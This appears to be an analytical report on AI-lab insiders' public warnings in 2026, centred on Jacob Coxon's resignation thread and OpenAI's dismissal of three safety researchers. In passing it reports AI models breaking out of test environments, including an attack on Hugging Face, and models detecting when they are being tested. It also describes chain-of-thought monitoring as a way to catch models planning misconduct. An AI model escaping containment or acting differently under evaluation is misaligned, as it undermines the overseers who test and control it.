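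OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Fortune that a stock-market listing in 2026 would be inadvisable, mainly because of growing concern about AI safety. A headline in the Israeli newspaper Globes, *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'*, credited Coxon's post with delaying a trillion-dollar listing, but the article leaves open whether he caused the delay or only prompted OpenAI to announce one it had already planned. President Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed.

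### Why Coxon and not Leike or Sharma?

Lichtenberg compares the thread with two earlier resignations on X.

| | Jan Leike, May 2024 | Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Jacob Coxon, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company he left | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Views | 6.1 million | Roughly 1 million | Over 100 million |
| Age of the post when counted | Not stated | 48 hours | Two days or less |
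| Coxon's views as a multiple | About 16 | About 100 | |

By paddo's later count of 169 million views, Coxon had about 28 times as many as Leike. The fairest comparison is probably between Coxon and Sharma after about two days, when Coxon had roughly 150 times as many views.

The gap in reposts was much smaller than the gap in views. Sharma's letter had about 5,000 reposts after 48 hours, or one for every 200 views, while Coxon's first message had about one for every 1,000 views when paddo looked. Reposts by ordinary users seem to explain only part of Coxon's lead in views. The rest may have come from X's ranking, a few very large accounts, or people who heard about the post elsewhere and looked for it.

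Coxon told Wired that the thread's reach was "basically a question of timing", and pointed to recent cases of AI systems escaping from test environments. Lambert agrees, and thinks events such as the Hugging Face attack had made people more receptive by September than they were to earlier warnings. Kokotajlo also appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast on the day of the thread.

Timing helps to explain why Coxon drew more attention than Sharma, who resigned five months before the attack, but it can't be the whole explanation. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the American government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI. Just before Coxon's thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that he worried that "no one is prepared" for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. Both warnings came amid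 the same news as Coxon's, and Pachocki and the founders were much more senior than Coxon, yet neither warning drew comparable attention.

Lichtenberg mainly suggests that the public had turned against the industry over data centres, the huge buildings full of computers that AI requires. In a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. The National reports that worries about AI's effect on bills and jobs had made it a central issue in November's midterm elections. That gave politicians a reason to respond to Coxon quickly.

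Public anger about data centres is a weaker explanation for the view counts. Hardly anyone was measuring opposition to data centres when Leike resigned, and it was just becoming the majority opinion when Sharma did. If that anger were the main cause, Sharma should have drawn more views than Leike, but he drew about a sixth as many. Leike was better known, which may explain the difference, but that would mean fame matters more than anger about data centres, and Coxon wasn't famous. Coxon's thread also never mentions data centres or electricity.

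Paddo credits the post's spread to Coxon's former colleagues, several of whom publicly agreed with him. Two Anthropic employees had done so by the time the AP published its story on September 9, early enough to help by giving reporters a second story and X's users something new to argue about. But the thread was already spreading very fast when they replied, and people at the company may have replied because it was. Amodei's agreement on September 13 came too late to matter, since the post already had nearly all its views. Paddo also exaggerates when he says that earlier critics met with silence from the companies they had left, because Altman answered Leike on X within a day or so.

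The three messages seem to differ substantially, although both Lichtenberg and paddo treat them as more or less the same. Leike complained about a company's priorities and how it allocated computing power. Sharma warned that "the world is in peril". Coxon told readers that the people building AI think it could kill them within a few years, which anyone can understand without knowing what a superalignment team is. Fear is the simplest story there is, according to Lambert, who thinks human extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing.

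Luck also affects how far a post travels. A large account might see a post at the right moment or miss it by an hour, and X's ranking can multiply the difference. Nobody can rerun September 8 to find out how often the same seven messages would have spread so widely. Lambert thinks nobody, including Coxon, knew how far the thread would go, and Coxon has said that the response surprised him. The news of that summer and the bluntness of the third message probably made a big audience possible, but they don't explain why the thread got 169 million views rather than, say, five million.

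### Availability cascades

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein built on this idea to describe an availability cascade. Someone voices an alarming belief, others repeat it, and each repetition makes it come to mind more easily and so seem more plausible. More people then repeat it, although nobody has produced new evidence.

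Lichtenberg applies the idea to Coxon and notes that a cascade can carry a true warning as well as a false one. So having 169 million views to Sharma's one million does not make Coxon more likely to be right. A reader who sees the thread, then a senator's reaction, then a television report may feel that three sources have confirmed the danger, even if the senator and the television reporter are both relying on the thread.

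A related idea is the information cascade, in which people sensibly set aside their own judgement and copy the crowd because so many others seem to have looked into the question, though most of them may have been copying too.

Paddo quotes the newsletter writer Zvi, who called the researchers' response a preference cascade, in which people who already hold a view privately start to voice it once they see others do so. An Anthropic researcher who agreed with Coxon had been thinking about the question for years. The thread made it easier for him to say what he thought, and its view count probably didn't persuade him. The public learned something from this about what researchers believe, but those beliefs don't measure the risk.

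### The posts nobody noticed

Leike, Sharma and Coxon all had enough readers for Fortune to write about them. Alberto says that many people like Coxon leave the industry for the same reasons, and that the public rarely hears of them because reporters prefer to cover moves between AI companies. Some presumably say nothing when they leave. Others may have posted a warning that a few hundred people saw, and no one keeps a list of those.

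Someone deciding whether to post can't judge the odds of being widely read from the three famous cases. Those cases would look the same if another 97 people had published warnings that reached almost nobody. It is also hard to test explanations for why the three spread without knowing about the posts that didn't. Perhaps a dozen researchers posted equally blunt warnings that September, with colleagues agreeing in the replies, and few people read them.

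Stories based on anonymous sources are even harder to measure. News organisations seldom publish readership figures for a single article, and there appears to be no public figure for Mills's November report on fearful staff or Piper's articles on OpenAI's exit papers. A figure from Axios or Vox would not be comparable to a post's view count, because a website typically counts a visit when someone opens an article, which takes more interest than scrolling past a post. It would also leave out people who read other outlets' rewritten versions of the story.

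Coxon also brought his warning to new people with each interview he gave that week, which an unnamed source can't do.

But a warning doesn't need a record audience to achieve something, as the OpenAI exit papers leaked to Vox had shown in 2024.

### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, ten weeks after the thread. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and it ended the day at $1.3 trillion, according to an AFP report in The Standard (2026). In September the Journal had reported that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $2 trillion. The AFP report does not link the lower price to Coxon, and investors may have had many reasons for paying less.

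Coxon spent the day outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, where protesters were demanding a ban on models that can build their own successors. An international news agency would now report his views, which would have been hard to imagine on the morning of September 8. He still believed that Anthropic planned to start using AI to build its own successors as early as 2027, and said the company should refuse to do so.

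In the thread he was optimistic that the companies could agree among themselves to slow down, but by November he had given up on that. "The only thing that will slow down the AI companies is political action," he told AFP.

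## Why readers believe or doubt a named insider

Most people who read Jacob Coxon's thread had never heard of him and couldn't test his claims about AI systems that don't exist yet, so they had to decide how far to trust him. Readers have roughly four reasons to believe someone in such a case: the speaker was in a position to know, has nothing to gain by lying, has support from other people, and says something specific enough to turn out wrong.

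Suppose a researcher writes that her managers cut a three-week safety test to five days. She worked on the test and sat in the meeting, so she was in a position to know how long it ran. She is a much weaker source on why the chief executive wanted the product out so soon. If she has no shares in a competitor and no job waiting at one, she gains little by inventing the story. A colleague who sat in the same meeting could back her up. The test records could also prove "five days" wrong, which makes it riskier to invent than a vague claim like "testing was too short" that no record could disprove.

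The same four grounds apply to unnamed people, but readers have to take more on trust. They can see how specific the claims in Mills's November article are. Her count of more than two dozen people suggests wide support, though readers can't tell how many of them had compared notes. Readers also can't see what each person stood to gain, and only Mills could ask them. Some worked at Anthropic, which had listed its shares five days earlier, and they probably owned some of those shares.

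A name lets readers look into the speaker's job and finances for themselves, and it lets people who know the speaker agree or object in public. But it is not really a reason to believe anyone. The exit papers that former OpenAI employees leaked to Vox were convincing without the employees' names.

### Costly signals

Anyone can claim to be sincere, so readers look for something that would be hard to fake. A costly signal is an act that supports a claim because an insincere speaker would lose more than they gained by doing it. For former AI lab staff, the act is usually giving up money.

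An example with invented numbers shows how much this should move a reader. Suppose a suspicious reader thinks that for every sincere person who posts a warning like Coxon's, two others are insincere and mainly want attention. The prior odds of sincerity are then 1 to 2, or a probability of about 33%. She then learns that the speaker gave up a large sum of money. She guesses that 30% of sincere speakers would do that, since most would wait for the money first, and that only 5% of insincere ones would.

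New odds = prior odds × (chance that a sincere speaker gives up the money ÷ chance that an insincere one does)

New odds = 1/2 × (0.30 ÷ 0.05) = 3

The odds that the speaker is sincere are now 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. For example, if 100 of 300 speakers are sincere, and 30 of them give up the money along with 10 of the other 200, then 30 of the 40 who gave it up are sincere.

The result depends on the ratio between the two guesses. An insincere speaker who is already rich might give up the same sum for the publicity. Raising the 5% guess to 20% lowers the probability of sincerity after the sacrifice to 43%.

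In the same example, 70 of the sincere speakers and 190 of the insincere ones keep their money, so a speaker who keeps it is about 27% likely to be sincere. The reader began at 33%, so she has learned very little, because most sincere people don't make large sacrifices either.

A former employee's willingness to give up money to speak out can be evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't show that the warning is true. Suppose 100 former employees sincerely believe their warnings, and only some are right about the danger. Those who are wrong are just as frightened, and there is no obvious reason they would be less willing to give up the money. If 30% of each group does so, the share who are right is the same among them as among the original 100.

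An insider's financial sacrifice can still matter indirectly, because a reader who had dismissed her as a liar now has to take her judgement into account. How much weight that judgement deserves depends on how well people in her position forecast the kind of outcome she is warning about, which can't be inferred from how much money she gave up.

### What Coxon gave up and what he kept

Coxon told Axios that he quit two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. If he had waited until about November 8, he would have owned some when the company listed eleven days later. By then most of his former colleagues had just become multimillionaires, according to the French version of an AFP interview with him (Boursorama, 2026). The English version, The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), says he left before his shares "fully vested", which could suggest,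 contrary to what he told Axios, that he kept a few.

Neither Axios nor AFP reported how much Jacob Coxon lost. He still had shares in OpenAI, so he could probably afford the loss more easily than Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected to lose most of his family's wealth. According to the Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he said the money barely affected his decision because he was so worried.

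Still, the timing counts in his favour. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months, collected the shares and then posted the same seven messages. He might have missed the best moment, since the attack on Hugging Face was recent in September, but a resignation in the weeks around a record stock-market listing would also have drawn attention.

His OpenAI shares caused him more trouble. On November 9 he spoke at Stanford University with the political scientist Rob Reich, who asked whether holding them undermined his credibility. Coxon agreed that they were "blood money". NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* takes its title from his explanation for keeping them. He said he would give the money away if he thought it would change anything. When Reich suggested that a donation would give him more moral authority, Coxon answered that Reich could also stop asking. Reich called that a dodge,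 and Coxon agreed.

People on social media ridiculed him. A few days later he reversed himself and pledged to give everything he makes from the shares to AI safety organisations, though he hadn't said which ones when AFP spoke to him on November 19.

The ridicule of Coxon is understandable, but it combines two complaints. One is that he profits from something he calls monstrous, which is a fair moral criticism. The other is that his shares give him a reason to mislead people. But he wants governments to slow OpenAI down, which would very probably make his shares lose value. His stake therefore gives him a reason to keep quiet, unless talk of extinction raises their value, as some sceptics believe.

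Coxon's pledge adds little to his credibility. He gives up nothing until he donates the money, and an insincere person facing the same mockery would have had every reason to make the same promise. Critics have raised similar doubts about the Giving Pledge, through which billionaires, including Sam Altman, promise to donate most of their wealth. They say there is little oversight to ensure that signatories do so, according to The Independent's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman joins Giving Pledge*. Coxon could make his promise more convincing by naming the recipients and signing something binding. He has not disclosed how much OpenAI equity he holds, so for now an outsider couldn't tell whether he had kept his word.

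He has been candid in ways that hurt him, though. Someone performing a role would probably have prepared a better answer than the one he gave at Stanford, where he said that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, that he might have done more good by staying to work on safety, and that he might even go back.

### What his colleagues confirmed

Within a day, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both still worked at Anthropic, had publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger leads the company's alignment research. Marks, who wrote in a personal capacity, leads a team that works on overseeing AI models. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) quotes both at length. A third supporter, Joe Benton, had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier and had meant to explain why later. Coxon's resignation prompted him to publish *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies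 accountable* (2026) on September 11.

News reports tended to say that these colleagues agreed with Coxon, but they agreed with some parts of the thread much more than others.

| Coxon's claim | Hubinger | Marks | Benton |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people building AI believe it could kill everyone | Agreed, and put the chance above 10% | Agreed, and wrote that senior staff worry most | Agreed, and described many former colleagues as terrified |
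| It could happen by the end of the decade | Gave his figure for "the next decade", which runs to 2036 | "In the next few years" | Feared that systems built in the next few years could permanently disempower humanity |
| The companies are locked in a race | Worried about AI that improves itself, which is happening faster than expected | Agreed, and added commercial incentives | Agreed, and wrote that competition makes every company underinvest in safety |
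| Neither company is acting responsibly | Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for superintelligence | Many staff "desperately want to slow down" | Blamed competition, not one particular company |

Coxon's first claim, about what his colleagues believe, has excellent support because one of those colleagues, Hubinger, said what he himself believes. Marks went further than Coxon by claiming that concern rises with seniority. Readers no longer had to rely on Coxon, who was 27 and had spent four months at the company.

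The accusation of irresponsibility has much less support. In the reply where he called Coxon correct, Hubinger also defended his employer's efforts and said he thought the risk from present models was low. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon never called the companies' safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure the companies were under, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic is "not clearly on track" to solve the problem fits that complaint fairly well.

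The three supporters also know each other and Coxon. Hubinger used to manage Benton. Benton and Coxon were on the same British team at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and three of its six members went on to work for AI companies, according to the Hindustan Times. The four have read much of the same research and worked in the same building, so their shared prediction of disaster is weaker evidence than the same prediction from strangers would be. Also, colleagues who think the danger is overblown may not have posted.

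Their numbers should make readers cautious too. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, The Free Press Journal reports. Hubinger's figure was "greater than 10 percent". That doesn't strictly contradict 70%, but the two men seem to disagree widely, and neither derived his figure from a measurement.

A broader survey found lower but not negligible estimates of the risk. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) cites a 2022 poll of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI, the typical answer rose to 10%. So Hubinger's view was not eccentric even in 2022, before most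 of the commercial pressure that sceptics now point to. However, the survey only measures what researchers believe, and they could be making the same mistake.

### Is it marketing?

AI companies have described their own technology as a threat to humanity. Fortune (2026) notes that sceptics see this as part of a push to make the products seem all-powerful. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that says its software might end civilisation is also saying that the software is extraordinarily capable, and investors may notice only the claim about capability. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon posted. On this view, he could have absorbed his employer's sales pitch while working there and then repeated it in good faith.

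Coxon anticipated the objection and wrote in the thread that it was "not a marketing stunt", but someone taking part in a stunt would write that too. His finances are better evidence. He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is true, but he could not have said the same about OpenAI.

Hubinger's reply is harder to explain as marketing. Shortly before his employer's stock-market listing, he wrote that the company had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, says that no public relations team would have approved the reply. Benton adds that Hubinger has worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before anyone got rich from language models. Marketing is a poor explanation for warnings from people who have left the labs, or who started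 worrying when there was nothing to sell, though it may well explain why some executives talk about extinction on stage.

The Hindustan Times reports that some AI enthusiasts regard Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plot to bring in global regulation that favours the biggest companies, and that they point to the advocates who spread his thread. Some of those advocates' groups have funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and puts a lot of money into AI safety. Coxon says the decision to leave was his own.

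The theory is somewhat plausible, because large companies can often absorb the cost of rules that would put a small competitor out of business. But it fits poorly with his later request, in November, that Anthropic refuse to use AI to build its own successors. That would hurt the leading companies first, because they are close to being able to do it.

### The next job

People who leave one AI organisation often join another. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a public complaint about its priorities and joined Anthropic, one of its main rivals, later that month. A reader could reasonably wonder whether he complained partly to get a new job, or whether he had come to see OpenAI as a competitor would. Anthropic markets itself as the more careful company, so it benefits greatly when a senior former OpenAI employee says that OpenAI neglects safety.

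But a sincere Leike would have made the same move. Someone who wants to do safety research, and thinks his employer gives it too little computing power, will look for a company that seems likely to fund it. In terms of the worked example, the two chances are close, so the move barely shifts the odds. It's more useful to look at the complaint itself. Reporters later found people and figures to support what he had written about compute.

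Coxon made a similar move earlier in 2026, leaving OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal. A week before he resigned, he had switched from training models to researching how to make them safer. He then criticised both companies and went to work for neither, so at least in September nobody could accuse him of promoting a new employer.

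Benton told readers in his second sentence that he was about to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. He also argued that companies should submit to independent assessments of the kind METR carries out, so his new employer would clearly benefit if governments took his advice. But a person who thinks outside checks are the answer would naturally go and work on them, and because he signed his post and named the job, readers can allow for any bias themselves. If a newspaper had described a source only as "a former Anthropic safety researcher", readers might not have known that the source had the same job waiting.

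### Forecasts and inside knowledge

Coxon was certainly in a position to know some things. He helped build GPT-4o at OpenAI, and he heard how colleagues at both companies talked when no reporter was present. He told Axios that models now detect when someone is testing them, and called this "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". This claim comes from his work, and other researchers can check it.

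Nobody has worked with a superintelligent system, so nobody can say from experience what one would do in 2029. His former colleague Will DePue described him to the Hindustan Times as a "normal researcher" with the concerns typical of people who know the technology well. He had specialised in training models rather than in safety. When someone with that background says that AI could kill us all, readers may think he is reporting something he saw inside the lab, but he could have made the same prediction from published research.

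The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear". She wanted evidence of specific negligence that somebody could correct, and thought that general alarm would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said that Coxon wasn't blowing the whistle on either company, because he told outsiders nothing new about their practices. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) quotes both critics and largely agrees with them. Forlini wanted screenshots, emails and an account of a moment when leaders ignored a warning sign.

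His confidentiality agreement might have kept him from publishing some details, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, so there may have been no incident to withhold. He only expected that a company under pressure to race would have to "cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing its models.

His admission that he hadn't witnessed a scandal at Anthropic makes him more believable, since someone inventing one would be unlikely to volunteer that. It also narrows his warning. The thread contains an informed person's forecast and his report, which others have confirmed, that many of his colleagues fear the same thing, but it isn't testimony about misconduct at the company.

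Other informed people draw different conclusions from the same events. Coxon sees the attack on Hugging Face and similar break-ins by AI models as early signs of a possible catastrophe. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far have generally been security incidents and that better security practices may be the more attainable place to start, but he declined to predict the future. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassuring about existing defences, saying that 10,000 agents working together would eventually find a way in.

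In July, Anthropic described three break-ins by its models as more a failure of operations than of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth, it shifted its emphasis to the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future and called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. The critics' interests deserve the same scrutiny. Nvidia sells the chips on which AI companies train their models, so a slowdown would cost it a lot of money, and Dinaburg's security company benefits if people decide they have a security problem. These interests don't make either man wrong, and Dinaburg readily admits that alignment looks much harder than his own work.

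Coxon's best-known claim is very hard to prove wrong because it is about what "could" happen. If everyone is alive in 2031, the fear may still have been reasonable. His later claim that Anthropic plans to start using AI systems to build their own successors as early as 2027 is more useful to a sceptic, because people should be able to see within about a year whether it did.

### No remedy

Forlini also complained that Coxon proposed no legislation, named no leader who should step down, and identified no project to shut down. That is a weak reason to disbelieve the thread, since a person can notice a danger without knowing how to remove it. The lack of a remedy would be more suspicious if Coxon had asked readers for money or votes.

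She thought the vagueness could have one benefit, because other researchers might find it easier to speak up if nobody expected them to bring proof.

Benton's post, three days after Coxon's thread, was much more practical, with proposals a legislator could draft. He wanted companies to disclose how fast their systems are improving and how close they are to AI that improves itself. He also asked for stricter reporting of safety incidents and near misses, and for minimum standards checked by independent assessors. He thought even holding progress at its current pace could be a win, but warned that companies that agreed to restrain themselves together would risk breaking competition law, so they would need legal cover. His post had 183 likes on Substack, a tiny fraction of what Coxon's thread got on X.

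## What reporters and editors check before they publish

Readers of Benton's post or Coxon's thread had only what the writer chose to include. A reporter who hears the same warning before publication can ask for more, and an editor can hold the story until the answers are good enough. Most of this work is asking people how they know things, and The Associated Press and The Washington Post publish rules for it.

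### How does she know?

Suppose the researcher with the shortened safety test takes her story to a newspaper with similar rules. The reporter might confirm her identity and her old job by asking for an employment letter and then calling someone who worked with her. This catches impostors and real employees who exaggerate their role.

When someone posts a warning directly, people who reply can do part of this check fairly well. Hundreds of people know who worked at a large AI company, and some of them will object if a stranger claims to have been a colleague. But hardly anyone knows who attended a particular meeting, so replies seldom confirm that the writer had access to what she describes.

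The reporter then checks how she knows each part of her account. She tells him that her managers cut the test short to meet a launch date, on orders from the chief executive. She saw the test stop after five days and heard her manager give the launch date as the reason, though that may not have been the real reason. She learned about the chief executive's orders from a colleague, so that claim is hearsay, and the reporter needs to find the colleague.

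Honest people often mix up these kinds of knowledge, and they can write a post without separating them. Coxon later told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, which would have been useful to include in his seven-message thread.

### Second sources and documents

The AP normally requires more than one source for anonymous material, and has reporters hold a story while they look for another source. It accepts a single source in rare cases, when someone in authority gives information so detailed that its accuracy isn't in question.

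A second source catches lies, faulty memories and misunderstandings, but only if that person's knowledge doesn't come from the first. Suppose people in the researcher's position are wrong one time in ten. If two of them make mistakes independently, both will be wrong about one time in a hundred. If the second is repeating what the first told him, the chance of error is still one in ten, even though the story looks better supported. If both sat in the same meeting, the chance is somewhere in between, because they could have misheard the same remark.

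Colleagues can corroborate the beliefs in a post by replying to it, as Evan Hubinger did when he said he shared Coxon's fear. But a colleague who confirmed the five-day test in a reply on X would be disclosing confidential information where his employer could see it.

If the researcher had kept a copy of the test schedule, the reporter would ask who made the file, when, and how she got it. He would compare its format, names and dates with papers he knows to be genuine, and ask the company about it. These checks catch forgeries, and also real documents that don't prove what the source thinks. A schedule showing a five-day test, for example, might be a draft that nobody adopted. Someone who posts a document online lets every reader examine it, which newspapers often don't do, but most readers have no genuine papers to compare it with. Vox, by contrast, could compare exit papers from several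 former OpenAI employees.

### The company's answer

Calling the company catches mistakes the researcher made because she didn't know something, such as that another team had run a later test. The AP expects its reporters to make a real effort to reach anyone a story shows in a bad light, and to give them reasonable time to answer. Someone posting on her own could also contact the company first, but that would alert her former employer's lawyers, and few people in her position would want to do that.

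A company's reply can be accurate and still leave out something important, so a reporter who relies on it alone can miss the story. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar, sent to OpenAI on October 29. They wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. Citing The New York Times, they added that the executives had said testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had replied to an earlier letter from Casar on August 31 without mentioning those warnings.

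### What an editor would have asked Sharma

An editor who hasn't met the source notices assumptions that the reporter and the source have both begun to take for granted. As far as anyone knows, no such editor read Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter of February 2026 before he published it. Scripps News quotes his line "The world is in peril" and reports that he found it difficult to ensure that Anthropic's principles truly guided its actions. As the company's head of safeguards research, he was in a good position to know.

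An editor would have wanted to know which decision he meant. It might have been releasing a model, changing a safety test, or refusing a request for staff, and readers would judge these very differently. A date would have let a reporter compare what Anthropic did with the safety commitments it had published at the time.

The editor would also have asked whose values Sharma meant, because his letter is compatible with two explanations. If Anthropic's managers had ignored the company's published principles, a reporter could have confirmed that and asked them to respond. If they had followed those principles but Sharma had come to want stricter ones, he had an honest disagreement with his employer and nobody had broken a promise.

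He might have refused to answer. He may have been under a confidentiality agreement, or he may never have meant the letter as an accusation, and an editor who insisted that he describe an incident could have pushed him into writing something he didn't want to. But people read the letter as evidence about Anthropic, and as evidence it is weak. Zoë Hitzig's essay in The New York Times gave readers much more to argue with. She objected to OpenAI's exploration of advertising in ChatGPT and explained how ads could give the company a reason to make users more dependent on the chatbot.

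### Lawyers and corrections

Before a risky story runs, a newspaper's lawyer usually reads it and asks what the paper could prove if the company sued. This catches wording that goes beyond the evidence. For example, a reporter may be able to prove that the test lasted five days but not that anyone "hid" the change. The researcher could pay a lawyer to read her post, but while the newspaper's lawyer wants strong evidence for each claim, hers would mainly want to protect her and might tell her to delete the five-day figure.

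Some errors get through anyway. The AP tells its staff to correct them quickly and label the correction. Someone who runs her own website can do the same, or change the text without telling anyone. On X, volunteers can write a note for a misleading post, and the note appears once enough contributors who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. This works well when a note can link to a public record, but there is no public record of how long a company tested an unreleased model.

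### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted ways with three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reprints the key passage, which cites "people familiar with the matter" and quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, The Wall Street Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. None of them had immediately answered The Wall Street Journal's requests for comment, and the early reports did not specify the information or who received it.

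The Journal had therefore established that OpenAI had dismissed the three and what it accused them of, but not whether the accusation was true. By that night, Sinkewicz (2026) had repeated the accusation for Fox Business, crediting the Journal, in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*. The progressive site Common Dreams ran the headline *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026). The three had not yet given their side.

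Current AI models often write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, and people can read it to catch a model planning something it shouldn't. Korbak and Balesni led an influential 2025 paper on preserving people's ability to do this, and Wang was one of the co-authors. Korbak and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that examined it.

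On October 8 all three fired safety researchers posted on X and published a four-page letter. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They urged OpenAI to keep its models' reasoning readable, keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, protect open discussion, and set clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety groups. They addressed the letter to board members and three of OpenAI's safety and advisory bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

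Each described a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak, whose post The Indian Express (2026) reprinted, wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. He said the company had put nothing in writing and given no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni wrote that the company had accused him of "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR. Wang said OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting, and had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.

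OpenAI's research leaders replied on X on October 9 that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the three researchers' dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. They agreed that the industry must preserve the ability to monitor its most capable models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an AP story carried by ABC News, notes that the company was no more specific about its reasons for the dismissals. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a "pattern of misconduct". Zvi points out that OpenAI would have expressed support for the letter's requests whether or not it meant to carry them out, so its agreement is very little evidence that it will.

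### What the Journal found next

In late October the Journal published a much fuller account, which the Indian newspaper Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI began looking for the leaker after The Information's September 1 story about Astra. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, as the suspected leaker and asked to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

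Greenblatt told the Journal that he had not leaked confidential information to The Information. METR had contracted him to help with the Hugging Face inquiry, and Korbak said he had talked to Greenblatt on Signal and on OpenAI's internal Slack. Balesni said OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt, and that he had removed company secrets from a proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

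Korbak's October 8 post does not mention Signal or the phone check. He wrote that OpenAI had given him no reason besides the way he communicated with METR. By late October, he and Balesni said that OpenAI's leaders had cited the disappearing messages. Both accounts can be true, because disappearing messages are a way of communicating and Greenblatt was working for METR. But a reader in early October would have liked to know about the messages, and an editor would probably have asked what had happened in the week before the dismissal.

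| Question | The researchers' account | OpenAI's account | Documented or undisputed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They raised safety concerns and worked with outside groups; the stated reasons were a pretext | They broke its rules on sensitive information | OpenAI dismissed all three after an internal investigation | What the larger "breach of trust" was |
| Did they share secrets? | No | They mishandled sensitive information | OpenAI suspected a leak about its model designs | What information, if any, reached an outsider |
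| Were the Signal chats misconduct? | Disappearing messages are normal security practice, according to Korbak | It had not approved Signal, but this was not the sole reason | Korbak and Balesni used disappearing messages | What the messages contained, and how clear the rules were |
| Did Wang misuse an executive's email? | She opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once | It had no problem with the access itself | She had access to the email | What OpenAI objected to |
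| Will OpenAI keep working with outside assessors? | They feared it would use the dismissals to pull back | It would continue | It signed agreements with METR and three other groups on November 16 | Whether the access matches what Sam Altman promised in September |

The podcast host Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that the reasons looked like pretexts because they were weak, differed from one another, and were given in simultaneous meetings. That suspicion is reasonable, but a leak investigation that searched three people's phones and accounts could easily find a different violation for each of them, and a company might well announce the results all at once. Balesni seems unsure. After the Journal's second report, he wrote that part of him hoped it was only a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI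 fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing its investigation file, though it may have legal reasons not to. The disappearing messages are presumably gone. In their October 29 letter, the House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it considered this grounds for dismissal. They asked for answers by November 13, but OpenAI does not appear to have made any public.

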